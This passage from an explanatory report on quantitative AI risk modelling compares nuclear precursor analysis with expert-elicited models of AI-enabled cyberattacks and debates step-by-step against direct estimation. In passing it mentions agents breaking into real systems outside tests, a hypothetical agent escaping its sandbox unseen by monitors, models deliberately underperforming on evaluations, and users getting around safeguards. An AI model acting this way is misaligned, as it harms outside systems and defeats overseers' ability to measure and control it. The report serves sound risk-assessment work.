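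Most of the risk comes from very few events. The NRC counted 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. Without those two reports, the NRC would have missed most of the risk. This is a strong reason to make reporting compulsory, because organisations have most to lose by admitting their worst failures.

The NRC also publishes the results. Its web page on the *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* links to a searchable database of every precursor since the programme began. The NRC (1999) had a goal of no more than one significant precursor a year.

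### AI incidents as precursors

In 2026 several AI laboratories disclosed unauthorised actions by agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. During security tests, some agents broke into real computer systems outside the test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that in a simulated environment a model had carried out attacks nobody had requested. None of these events was a catastrophe, but in each an agent completed some of the steps that could lead to one. The break-ins therefore resemble reactor precursors, although the simulated attacks are closer to a bench test.

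An analyst could treat such an event much as the NRC treats a failed pump. Imagine a laboratory that runs an agent 200,000 times a year, and suppose the agent escapes from its test environment once in 50,000 runs, or four times a year. After an escape, the laboratory's monitors fail to notice with probability 0.2. If they do, the defenders of the outside system fail to prevent serious harm with probability 0.05. The expected number of serious accidents is

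$$4 \times 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.04 \text{ a year},$$

or one every 25 years.

The analyst can count the escapes, but the other two probabilities would have to come from tests or experts. An incident therefore replaces expert judgement only for the steps that occurred. For the other steps, the NRC can use its long records of pumps, valves and generators.

For each real incident, the analyst would need several kinds of record:

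- a log of what the agent did and when somebody noticed
- the version of the model, its instructions, and the tools and permissions it had
- which safeguards worked, which failed, and which the testers had deliberately switched off
- the number of similar runs in which nothing went wrong

Without the last of these, nobody can say whether escapes are common or rare. Without the record of safeguards, an analyst might count a protection that testers removed as one the agent defeated. Laboratories would also have to report small failures, including those a person caught within minutes. Nuclear analysts can look for trends across ten years because reactors change slowly, but even with full records, an incident involving a retired AI model may reveal little about its successor.

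Jackson and colleagues say that AI near misses are "not well documented". Public databases exist, including the MIT AI Incident Tracker, but the workshop participants worried that these records are a biased selection and that developers report successes more readily than failures. Many entries record an incident without describing the tools or capabilities involved, and it is often unclear how much the AI contributed and how much a person did.

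New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to report critical safety incidents. These reports should capture some of the most serious events, which contribute most to the total risk. But they will probably leave out minor failures, comparable to a valve at a nuclear plant being closed for four minutes, and analysts need data on those to learn how often each safeguard works.

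Jackson and colleagues also propose a trusted body, independent of government and industry, to collect reports. They base it on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which they say was a response to companies' reluctance to share data directly with regulators. They would add legal protection for people who report in good faith. This might bring in frank accounts that a regulator would never hear, but voluntary reports cannot show how often incidents happen. Measuring that would require developers to report both every incident of a defined kind and the number of runs.

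AI analysts would also need a model to compare the incidents with. When the NRC began to study precursors in 1979, it already had WASH-1400's event trees. AI laboratories have incidents but no agreed event trees. Researchers could start drawing them now, even if nobody yet trusts the overall risk estimates they produce.

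## How experts' estimates are used to model AI-enabled harm

Researchers have built at least one set of AI misuse models that closely resemble event trees, using expert estimates where a reactor analyst would use failure records. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method. Analysts choose scenarios, break each one into factors, estimate the factors without AI, choose measurable indicators of AI capability, ask experts how the factors change as capability grows, and combine the answers by simulation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Most of the core team works at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management.

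### Four factors

Because nobody can model every possible cyberattack, Murray and colleagues sorted attacks by attacker, victim and method, which gave 560 combinations. They dropped unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence networks, along with near-duplicates and attacks where AI would add little. They also favoured attacks that have been common in the past. This makes it easier to base the estimates on records, but it steers the analysis away from attacks that only AI would make possible.

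Each scenario has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. Their product is the expected damage per year. Take an invented case with 100 attackers who each make 5 attempts a year, succeed 4 percent of the time and do $1 million of damage per success:

$$100 \times 5 \times 0.04 \times \$1\text{ million} = \$20\text{ million}.$$

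Suppose that with AI each attacker makes 8 attempts and succeeds 6 percent of the time. The expected damage rises to $48 million.

| What changes | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $20 million |
| Attempts only | $32 million |
| Success rate only | $30 million |
| Both | $48 million |

The separate increases of $12 million and $10 million add up to less than the total increase of $28 million because the extra attempts also succeed at the higher rate. Murray and colleagues divide such joint increases using Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the changes could happen. The extra attempts add $12 million if they come first and $18 million if they come second, so their share is $15 million, or 54 percent of the increase. The higher success rate accounts for the other $13 million.

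The success rate is itself the product of the probabilities of the steps an attacker has to complete. The team took these steps from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods with 14 broad categories, and kept only those whose failure would stop the attack. Suppose the 4 percent comes from three steps with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. If AI raises the 0.2 to 0.3, the attack succeeds 6 percent of the time. Raising the 0.5 to 0.6, also a ten-point increase, gives only 4.8 percent. AI therefore adds most to the risk when it helps with the steps that usually stop attackers. The team didn't ask experts about steps that already succeed at least 85 percent of the time, because making such a step certain would raise the attack's overall chance of success by at most 18 percent in relative terms.

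Analysts also have to decide how to combine the probabilities of alternative routes. If an attacker can get into a network by one route with probability 0.3 and by another with probability 0.2, and can try both with independent outcomes, the chance of getting in is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.06 = 0.44. If trying one route rules out the other, the chance is at most 0.3.

For the estimates without AI, the team used figures from law enforcement, government agencies and security companies, mostly from the two or three years before attackers widely adopted AI. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each scenario. To test the reviews, the team falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities it sent to one reviewer, and the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it shows only that an expert can spot an invented number. Attackers seldom publicise their failures, so a success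 rate of 4 percent may rest on a poor count of attempts. A reviewer who starts from someone else's figures may also stay close to them.

### What a test score is meant to tell the experts

Nobody has records of how AI changed each factor, so the team used benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring AI systems. Benchmarks are cheap and can be run on almost any system. The team considered about two dozen in cybersecurity and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench is built around 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them, and the AI has to detect, exploit or repair them.

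For each factor, the experts look at about five tasks of increasing difficulty. They imagine an AI system for which one of these is the hardest task it can solve more than nine times out of ten. They then estimate what the factor would be if the attackers had full access to that system. For example, they might estimate how likely a certain criminal group would be to complete a certain step of the attack. They give a best guess and a range, as in the IDEA protocol.

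Once the experts have answered for every level, an analyst can read off the estimated risk of a new AI system from its benchmark scores. This is the method's main attraction, since laboratories release new systems much faster than anyone can convene a panel. The method works only if experts can tell from a benchmark task how much an AI system would help a real attacker.

### A pilot with one step

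An earlier pilot suggests that experts find this very hard. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked about a single step, in which a criminal group attacking a large company creates malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25 percent.

The organisers invited twenty experts. Eleven accepted, and seven answered every question in a two-hour online workshop. The organisers removed the answers of two people who had misread the question. The experts considered five Cybench puzzles, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. They had 15 minutes per puzzle to make an estimate, discuss it and estimate again. They estimated that the AI systems of the time raised the chance of success from 25 percent to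 between 30 and 35 percent, and that a system able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40 and 65 percent.

The second range is wide mainly because the experts had talked in two separate groups that reached different conclusions. On the fourth puzzle, three people in one group gave final estimates of 55, 60 and 60 percent, and two in the other both gave 33 percent. The five estimates average 48 percent, a figure that none of the experts gave. Members of the more worried group argued that many criminals have limited technical skill, so an AI that could solve such puzzles would help them a great deal. The others argued that competition puzzles are neater and more isolated than the problems in real malware development, and that few people know how to use a language model well.

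The discussions probably widened the gap. One member of the more worried group started at 40 percent on the fourth puzzle, close to the other group's first estimates of 32 and 35 percent, but moved to 55 percent after the discussion. With so few people, the split could also be due to which experts happened to be in each group.

Murray and colleagues call the distance between a test result and its practical meaning the "inference gap", and think more competition puzzles won't close it. The experts had the same information about what the imagined AI could do but disagreed about whether that kind of skill matters to a criminal, so measuring the skill better would not have settled the argument. Some participants also said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty made them feel they should raise their estimate each time.

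### Nine experts and one kind of ransomware

For the cyber study, the team approached 43 experts and recruited nine. The experts estimated one scenario in full, in which a moderately skilled group hacks a small company, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. Ten factors at five levels of capability would have required 50 estimates per expert in each round, but the team left out the steps that nearly always succeed. Between the two rounds, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) led a discussion. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

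To combine the answers, the team fitted a curve to each one. For an amount such as the damage per attack, the curve has the mean

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6},$$

where $m$ is the most likely value and $a$ and $b$ are the ends of the curve. If these are $1 million, $0.5 million and $6 million, the mean is $1.75 million, well above the most likely value because the expert sees more room for error on the high side.

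A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. Taking all the factors from one expert at a time keeps each expert's assumptions together. The method also amounts to averaging the experts' distributions with equal weights, so one extreme expert can dominate the mean, as in Livermore's earthquake study. The team gave the experts some practice with calibration but did not weight their estimates by performance.

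The simulations covered three levels of capability. The team used the scores in the table to place the best AI systems of October 2025 on its scale.

| AI available to attackers | Cybench | BountyBench | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or none that helps | 0% | 0% | Baseline |
| Best systems of October 2025 | 55% | 12.5% | Above the baseline in seven of nine scenarios |
| A system that solves every task | 100% | 100% | Much higher again |

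In the ransomware scenario, both the expected damage and the uncertainty grew with AI capability. The experts' combined distribution was so lopsided that at least three quarters of the simulations produced less damage than the mean. A minority of very bad outcomes therefore determined the headline figure. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 1.

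Some of the answers look like mistakes. One expert put a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same estimate at every level of capability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, reasoning that an outlier should be less confident. The correlation averaged 0.38 but was only 0.08 for one expert. This test is weak because an outlier with good evidence has no reason to give a wider range. It also cannot show whether the group as a whole was right.

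Estimated risk rose more steeply with progress on BountyBench than on Cybench. BountyBench uses flaws in real software, so experts may learn more about real attacks from success on it. But its tasks are also harder, and the five the team chose may span a wider range of difficulty. The team had also linked each benchmark to a different set of factors. The result supports building more realistic tests, but it doesn't establish that BountyBench is the better guide to harm.

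For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from language models playing the part of cybersecurity experts. These scenarios ranged from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and none of the four factors drove the increase in all of them. At the capability level of October 2025, AI added most to amateur phishing. Two pairs of scenarios compared small and large targets to test whether AI would let attackers take on larger ones. The ransomware pair gave no clear sign of this, and the results for attacks on infrastructure were mixed.

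In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that the AI of the time could slow down or mislead a skilled attacker. But Murray and colleagues found that part of the drop came from how the simulated experts stated their uncertainty. For example, if the baseline damage follows the lopsided curve above, its mean is $1.75 million. A simulated expert might raise the most likely value to $1.2 million to allow for AI, but give a narrow range of $0.8 million to $1.6 million. The new mean would be $1.2 million, so the estimated damage would fall by 31 percent even though the expert thinks AI makes attacks worse.

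The team advises against using its exact figures to make decisions. In December 2025, it published one baseline model in full as an example and planned to release the rest.

### Bands, costs and networks

Because the experts disagreed so much, analysts might do better to ask for less precise estimates. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands with ten levels, which combine the severity of a harm with its likelihood. Murray and colleagues describe the likelihood in this method as the product of three probabilities: that an AI system has a dangerous capability, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. If an assessor puts these at 0.9, 0.1 and 0.005, the likelihood is 0.00045, which falls in the band between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The assessor could be wrong by a factor of two and still choose the right band.

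However, expected damage can change substantially without moving to a different band. In the invented case, AI raised it from $20 million to $48 million, and both figures lie between $10 million and $100 million. A company could more than double the risk, or halve it with safeguards, and stay in the same band. Bands are useful for a first look across many kinds of harm, where the estimates may differ by factors of thousands, but less useful for deciding whether a particular safeguard is worth its cost.

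Analysts can also ask about the resources an attack takes instead of probabilities. In a 2025 framework that Murray's team cites, Rodriguez and others used more than 12,000 incidents to find the steps that take up at least a tenth of an attack's resources, and measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps need. This reduction can lead to more attacks even if each one is no more likely to succeed. Murray's team accounts for this only through its estimates of how many attackers there are and how often they try.

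In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson and other researchers propose using a Bayesian network to help regulators judge whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked probabilities that an analyst can update as evidence arrives. Theirs can combine benchmark results, expert attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour and the state of defences into one probability. Murray's team also uses Bayesian networks, but mainly to add up the damage from a particular kind of attack.

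An invented example shows how the updating works. Suppose analysts start with a 10 percent probability that a new system is over the threshold. A test flags 90 percent of the systems that are over it and 20 percent of those that aren't. If the test flags this system, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 0.33.$$

If a separate test with the same error rates also flags it, the probability rises to 0.69. But if the tests share a flaw, such as using tasks the system saw in training, the second result adds little, and the probability should stay closer to 0.33. A network lets the analyst include that shared cause explicitly, though someone still has to estimate how strong it is.

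The drawback of these networks is the number of estimates they need. A yes-or-no question that depends on five other yes-or-no questions needs 32 probabilities, and one that depends on eight needs 256. Jackson and colleagues also note that the standard form of these networks cannot contain loops. To model attackers and defenders responding to each other, the analyst has to add a copy of the network for each successive period, which multiplies the number of estimates again.

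The two approaches could complement each other, since detailed attack scenarios could supply some of the inputs for a judgement about a threshold. The inference gap affects both approaches because they depend heavily on turning test results into probabilities of harm.

### When AI reaches the top of the scale

Murray's team required benchmarks that AI systems had not yet mastered. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of the Cybench puzzles. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20 percent in early 2025, and by that October Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 to 60 percent. Laboratories have since released several generations of stronger systems, so the middle row of the table above no longer describes the best AI attackers might obtain.

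A benchmark becomes useless for this purpose once it is saturated, meaning that AI systems solve nearly all of it. Suppose the $48 million in the invented case is the estimate for a system that solves every task. A later system also solves every task, but in practice it raises attackers' success rate to 12 percent. The expected damage is now $96 million, but an analyst using the same scale would still estimate $48 million. The gap would keep growing with each new system, and analysts couldn't detect it from the scores.

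The analyst can extend the scale by finding a harder benchmark and consulting the experts again, but this takes eight weeks for each scenario, which is slow compared with the pace of new releases. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop also worried about saturation. They welcomed a move towards more open-ended tests such as the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI system has to carry out an attack. A result from a cyber range leaves less for experts to infer than a solved puzzle does. Murray's team is working on adding such tests to its models.

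A benchmark may measure the wrong thing even when AI systems score well below its maximum. Cybench and BountyBench don't directly test whether an AI system can deceive people, which is central to phishing, and they contain no information about how many people will take up cybercrime or how large a ransom they will demand. The experts had to infer all of this from an AI system's skill with code. Some objected that the benchmark task they were shown had little to do with the step they were supposed to estimate.

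Errors in the scores would affect every scenario. If testers fail to draw out what a system can do, or if the system deliberately underperforms, its score will be too low, and so will every estimate derived from it. Murray and colleagues left this possibility out of their calculations, but they expect it to outweigh every other source of uncertainty once analysts include it.

The team also introduced an error in the other direction by assuming that every attacker in a scenario has unrestricted use of the AI. If safeguards denied the AI to half the attackers in the invented case, the expected damage would be $34 million instead of $48 million. Murray and colleagues justify their assumption by citing reports that determined users can still get around the safeguards on leading systems. They suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve.

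### Defences that stay fixed

In the cyber models, attackers improve while their victims' defences stay the same. Murray and colleagues reason that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. US government analysts assessing bioterrorism made the opposite simplification, treating attackers' choices as fixed while defenders' choices changed.

That may be true for a while, particularly where the victim is a small infrastructure operator that is slow to change its systems. But defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws in their own software, and rising losses would give them a strong reason to do so. Suppose that in the invented case companies respond to the extra attacks and bring the success rate down from 6 percent to 3 percent. The expected damage is

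$$100 \times 8 \times 0.03 \times \$1\text{ million} = \$24\text{ million}.$$

Most of the $28 million increase has disappeared. An estimate that assumes fixed defences shows what companies stand to lose if they do nothing, which helps them decide what to spend on security, but it is a poor forecast of what they will lose.

The team could ask the experts for each estimate twice, once assuming current defences and once assuming defences that also use AI. That would double the estimates in each round from 50 to 100, and the experts would have to imagine both an AI system and defences that do not exist yet. Jackson's network could include defences as variables, but somebody would still have to supply the probabilities.

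### Checking the estimates against events

Murray and colleagues argue that numbers are easier to prove wrong than words. If the model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and consistent records show no change, something in the model needs correcting. As an example, they cite its prediction that ransomware groups will, on average, carry out substantially more attacks that combine theft with encryption once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench. They think the rise would be large enough for security companies to notice.

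The test provides limited evidence about the experts' estimates because either result could have several explanations. If the rise did not appear, the experts might have overestimated AI, but defenders might also have adapted, safeguards might have held, or criminals might have been slow to adopt the new tools. If the rise did appear, it could have other causes, since ransomware groups change their methods from year to year. The team acknowledges that AI capability and criminal activity are both changing, which makes it hard to trace a change in one to the other.

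Controlled experiments avoid much of this because the experimenters can keep the task and the defences the same for everyone. The team hopes to publish predictions before uplift studies take place and then compare them with the results. Such an experiment could test one step at a time, though nobody can run a realistic one on state espionage.

Both kinds of check would miss rare disasters. The experts estimate average damage, but a few attacks may do far more harm than the rest. Suppose that in the invented case one successful attack in 10,000 costs $10 billion. That alone would add $1 million to the average damage per success, doubling the baseline risk. With 20 successes a year, such an attack would happen about once in 500 years, so the records would almost certainly not include one. The team recommends modelling these extremes separately.

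By December 2025 the team had not compared its models with data on real incidents. In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues, including Murray, still listed validation among the least developed parts of the field. They suggest checking parts of a model when the whole cannot be checked. They also suggest testing whether its conclusions survive reasonable changes to the inputs, though a model that passes this test could still be wrong.

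### Other kinds of harm

SaferAI has begun to apply the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researcher Luca Righetti has already made similar estimates for biology. For example, he asks how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. This approach starts from a measured effect on people, so it avoids some of the guesswork of interpreting a benchmark.

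Cybercrime was a good place to start partly because the steps could be taken from the ATT&CK catalogue. According to Jackson and colleagues, neither weapons of mass destruction nor loss of control over AI has an equivalent. There are also few past attacks from which to estimate a baseline. The rarity of biological attacks puts an upper limit on how often they happen without AI, but multiplying a baseline by an estimated uplift fails when the baseline is zero. If no amateur group has ever attempted a certain kind of attack, tripling the number of attempts still gives none. The experts would have to estimate the number of attempts with AI directly, with no record to start from.

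Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes, cannot happen without AI, so the step of estimating a baseline does not apply in the same way. SaferAI is pursuing a more qualitative approach for this risk.

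## Asking about each step or about the total

SaferAI's analysts asked their nine experts about the parts of the risk from AI-assisted ransomware, such as the number of attackers and the chance of completing each step, and calculated the total damage for a year themselves. This method is called decomposition. In direct estimation, the analysts describe an AI system and the situation around it as fully as they can, and the experts estimate the yearly damage. Direct estimation can still be part of a formal elicitation, in which experts give ranges and written reasons, then estimate again after discussion.

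In 2026, commenters discussed whether to ask about each step or about the total under *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's LessWrong post summarizing its method. Fabien Roger, who works on empirical AI safety, expected more accurate totals from asking for them directly. Jakub Krys of SaferAI defended asking about each step.

### Roger's objections and SaferAI's answers

Roger argued mainly that experts who estimate a total can allow for things the formula leaves out. Criminals may launch far more attacks once attacks become profitable. Companies may spend more on defence as their losses grow, or use AI to repair their own software, and governments may step in if the damage gets bad enough. Krys agreed that the models' biggest drawback was probably that they assume a fixed world, but doubted that experts would do better in their heads. Neither offered evidence on this point. One of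 SaferAI's experts apparently forgot the baseline figure while answering a narrow question, so it seems optimistic to expect people to remember half a dozen reactions when they answer a broad one. A question about the total should at least list those reactions.

Krys also reported that experts find narrow questions easier to think about and to agree on. Roger called agreement a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. In the invented case from the cyber models, two experts might agree that AI raises attackers' success rate from 4 to 6 percent against today's defences. One expects $48 million of damage a year, but the other thinks companies will respond and expects $24 million. If the analysts ask only about today's defences, they will record agreement and publish $48 million, and nobody will learn that one expert rejects the model.

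Krys answered that people who disagree about a total may be imagining different scenarios, and that a narrow question makes this less likely. The NRC's experience supports this, since several of its experts once answered a different question from the one the organisers asked. But in SaferAI's pilot, experts split sharply over a single step. Krys also conceded that letting experts imagine their own scenarios might usefully average over many assumptions, though SaferAI had not tested this. Both arguments are sound, and analysts could address both by asking narrow questions and then checking whether the experts accept the formula.

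Krys's strongest point was that asking about each step shows where the risk comes from. In SaferAI's ransomware model, attackers without AI fail more often at gaining administrator rights than at spreading from one machine to others. With the AI of late 2025, they fail more often at spreading. A security team could use that finding even if the total was wrong, and couldn't get it from a single figure for damage.

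Roger wanted experts to give their reasons, with explicit models if they liked, because this makes a forecast easier to audit. But he would use narrow estimates as evidence for a judgement about the total rather than calculate the total from them with a formula. He suspected that narrow elicitation plus a model would not do much better than asking one competent group, such as the AI evaluation organisation METR, to judge the risk as best it could. He added that he didn't know the field well.

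### What the experiments tested

Krys also cited a textbook on elicitation that lists three studies, from 1988, 1994 and 1996, in favour of detailed questions. He noted that they were old and might not apply to SaferAI's kind of model. In the last of them, *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), business students gave probabilities for 32 general-knowledge questions, either directly or by way of a related event. To judge whether A is true by way of B, a person estimates three probabilities, which the researcher combines:

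$$P(A) = P(B)\,P(A \mid B) + P(\text{not } B)\,P(A \mid \text{not } B).$$

The combined answers were more accurate than the direct ones and more stable when the students repeated the questionnaire. The study's explanation is that combining the parts reduces random error and makes overly extreme answers rarer, which makes sense for a formula that is a weighted average. An attack model instead multiplies the probabilities of its steps, so the result is lower than any of them and the errors can build up. Moderating extreme answers may also make an estimate less accurate when the event really is very rare. The study therefore gives SaferAI's method little support.

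Other experiments did test multiplication. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), J. Scott Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon gave 151 people problems either whole or in parts. People gave better answers when they worked in parts, especially when they knew little about the subject. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong tried to find out when the technique works. They recruited 280 people through a student newspaper in Oregon and randomly assigned them to estimate quantities outright or in parts. The table gives the typical error for five of the ten quantities as a ratio, where 2 means that an answer was twice or half the correct figure.

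| Quantity | Correct answer | Error, direct | Error, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |

Estimating in parts did better for five of the six very large quantities, though the improvement was statistically clear for only three. It did worse for three of the four smaller ones. The question about Argentine immigrants went badly because people disagreed about each part as much as about the total. Their median estimate of the US population, one of the parts, was off by a factor of nearly two.

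A rough calculation shows how much easier the parts have to be. If an expert's estimate of each of five steps is typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by

$$1.5^{\sqrt{5}} \approx 2.5.$$

If an expert's estimates for five steps are each off by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction, their product is off by a factor of $1.5^5$, or about 7.6. Asking about each step is worthwhile if a direct estimate of the total would typically be off by more than that.

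None of these experiments tested estimates of rare events. MacGregor and Armstrong expected very small numbers, such as an American's yearly chance of dying from botulism (about one in 100 million), to confuse people as much as very large ones do. Almanac questions also have formulas that are correct by definition, such as the number of accidents being the number of drivers times the accidents per driver, while an attack model may leave something out.

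Studies of experts and forecasters are less favourable to decomposition. Hammond, Hamm and colleagues (1984) compared how experts reached their judgements and found that intuition was often more accurate than analysis. Analysis occasionally produced very large errors, but these did not fully explain its poorer record. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a 2006 review of forecasting research that found very few comparisons between estimating the parts and estimating the whole. Estimating the parts did better in those few, but most of the tasks involved extending a series of past figures. According to the review, decomposition can also reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when there are so many questions that people get tired. Experts in SaferAI's design make up to 50 estimates per round, so fatigue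 could reduce their accuracy.

The Space Shuttle offers one comparison of the two methods for a rare disaster. A thorough step-by-step study before the Challenger accident would have come closer to NASA's later figure than the working engineers' direct estimate did, but analysts worked this out long afterwards. The managers' direct estimate was much lower than the engineers', so the choice of expert mattered far more than the choice of method. Wright, Bolger and Rowe conclude in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* that experts often give poor probabilities without background data and feedback, and neither method supplies these.

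### When the steps succeed together

Multiplying the average probability of each step gives the right total only if the steps are independent. Reactor analysts ran into this problem with common-cause failures. Take an attack with five steps, each with a 0.3 chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds with probability

$$0.3^5 \approx 0.0024.$$

But perhaps the experts are unsure how good the attackers' AI is. In half of the possible cases it gives every step a 0.5 chance, and in the other half 0.1. Each step still averages 0.3, but the attack now succeeds with probability

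$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.5^5\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.1^5\right) \approx 0.0156,$$

which is more than six times higher. Nearly all of this comes from the cases in which the AI is good. The experts were right about every step, and the whole error came from multiplying the averages.

An analyst can get the correct total by asking how likely each step is once the earlier ones have succeeded. An attacker who has completed the first step probably has the better AI, so the second step has a 0.43 chance of success, the third 0.48, and the last two about 0.50 each. Few people can work out these probabilities in their heads. It is easier to ask about the steps separately for an attacker with the better AI and one without it, and then ask how likely each case is, although this takes eleven estimates instead of five.

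SaferAI's questions already do some of this, because each one states how capable the AI is. The steps can still depend on one another through anything the benchmark score doesn't determine, such as the attackers' skill or whether an AI that solves puzzles can help in a real attack. Krys said the team could link the factors with copulas, functions that join separate distributions, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link. Jackson and colleagues warn that such extra quantities can be so uncertain that adding them defeats the purpose.

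Dependence can also make a calculated total too high. For example, attackers might make 5 attempts each in a quiet year and succeed 6 percent of the time. In a busy year they might make 15, but only 2 percent succeed because companies are on guard. Either way, each attacker succeeds 0.3 times a year on average. If quiet and busy years are equally common, multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives 10 × 0.04 = 0.4, a third too high.

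Roger thought that dependence mattered less than whether the model included every consideration that could greatly change the total. A sixfold error suggests that dependence can matter just as much. The reactions he had in mind are also partly a form of dependence, because they link the number of attacks to the chance that each one succeeds.

### Long lists and missing routes

Some critics argue that an analyst can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough steps that must all happen. They call this the multiple stages fallacy. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one critic guessed that the fallacy might explain why their probabilities differed so much from the report's.

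One cause is that people judge each step from today's position instead of assuming that the earlier steps have already happened. An expert estimating how likely criminals are to stay hidden in a network for a month may think of ordinary criminals, though only skilled ones will have got in. People may also be reluctant to call anything nearly certain. If ten steps each have a 0.99 chance of success, all ten succeed with probability 0.90, but an expert who never goes above 0.9 for any step will get at most 0.35.

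The list may also leave out other ways of reaching the same end. If a step succeeds with probability 0.3, but 40 percent of the attackers who fail can get past it with stolen passwords, the real chance of getting past the step is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, which nearly doubles the total for the whole attack. In a much broader forecast, *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives probabilities for six steps towards an existential catastrophe by 2070, and their product is 30 percent. Its estimate for any existential catastrophe brought about by AI, whether or not it followed those steps, is about 35 to 40 percent.

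These are reasons to check a low total, but they don't prove it wrong. Someone who rejects the product of the step estimates because it feels too low is relying on a direct estimate of the total, which may be no better. Adding up separate estimates for many scenarios can also produce a total that is too high, because people tend to judge an event more likely when somebody spells out the ways it could happen.

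### Asking for both

Krys said SaferAI would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to calibrate the detailed model and find where its steps are unrealistic. So far it had lacked the time, and the money to pay experts.

The experts should probably give the total first, in private, so that the calculated figure can't anchor them. They would then estimate each step, see what total their answers imply, and explain any gap between the two totals. If an expert's steps imply $48 million but the direct estimate is $24 million, the expert may be expecting companies to respond, and the analyst can add that to the model. If the direct estimate is $150 million, the expert may have in mind a kind of attack the model leaves out. An expert who can't explain the gap has probably made a mistake in one of the two estimates.

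Some evidence suggests that this kind of checking helps. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* reports an experiment in which making people's probabilities consistent with one another always improved accuracy. But MacGregor and Armstrong describe an earlier study in which people who had estimated a quantity in two ways tended to settle on a figure in between. Choosing a figure between $24 million and $150 million doesn't explain why the two estimates differ, so the analyst should keep both original figures and ask the expert for the reason before allowing any change.

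The analyst also shouldn't scale the steps until their product matches the direct total, because the model would then no longer provide separate evidence about the size of the risk. It could still show which step matters most, which may be enough for some purposes. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different totals and still identify the same safeguard as the most helpful. A company could use that result to choose between safeguards, but a regulator enforcing a limit on expected damage would also need to know the total.

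### A test of the two methods

The Effective Altruism Forum post suggests a small experiment in which four forecasters make 70 forecasts between them, spending 20 minutes on each and using steps for a random selection. That would take each forecaster less than six hours. A test for AI misuse would need questions from that field, which cyber ranges could supply. Experts would estimate how often an AI agent would succeed at a simulated attack, half of them directly and half by steps, with the same information and time. Researchers would then have the agent attempt the attack thousands of times and count how often it succeeded. The two groups of experts would swap methods for the next attack.

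The attacks should include some that succeed only about once in 1,000 runs. In 10,000 runs, such an attack would succeed about ten times, enough to expose an estimate that is ten times too low. The researchers could also start some agents partway through the attack to measure each step separately, then put the measured rates into the organisers' formula. If the formula still gave the wrong total, the fault would lie in the model, as Roger suspects, and not in the experts' answers. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) compared direct estimates with two kinds of decomposition in *Divide and conquer?*. The researchers could similarly add a third group that chooses its own steps, to show whether experts do better with a model they believe in.

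A simulated network has no criminals looking for profit and no companies that respond to losses, so these questions would favour estimating each step. The test would therefore also need questions about real outcomes that will be known within a year, such as the number of ransomware victims or the average ransom. If Roger is right, direct estimates should be more accurate on those. With an estimate by each method for every question, 70 questions would probably be enough to detect a method that does better two thirds of the time, but it would take about 200 to detect one that does better 60 percent of the time.

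## How accurate experts, forecasters and language models have been about AI

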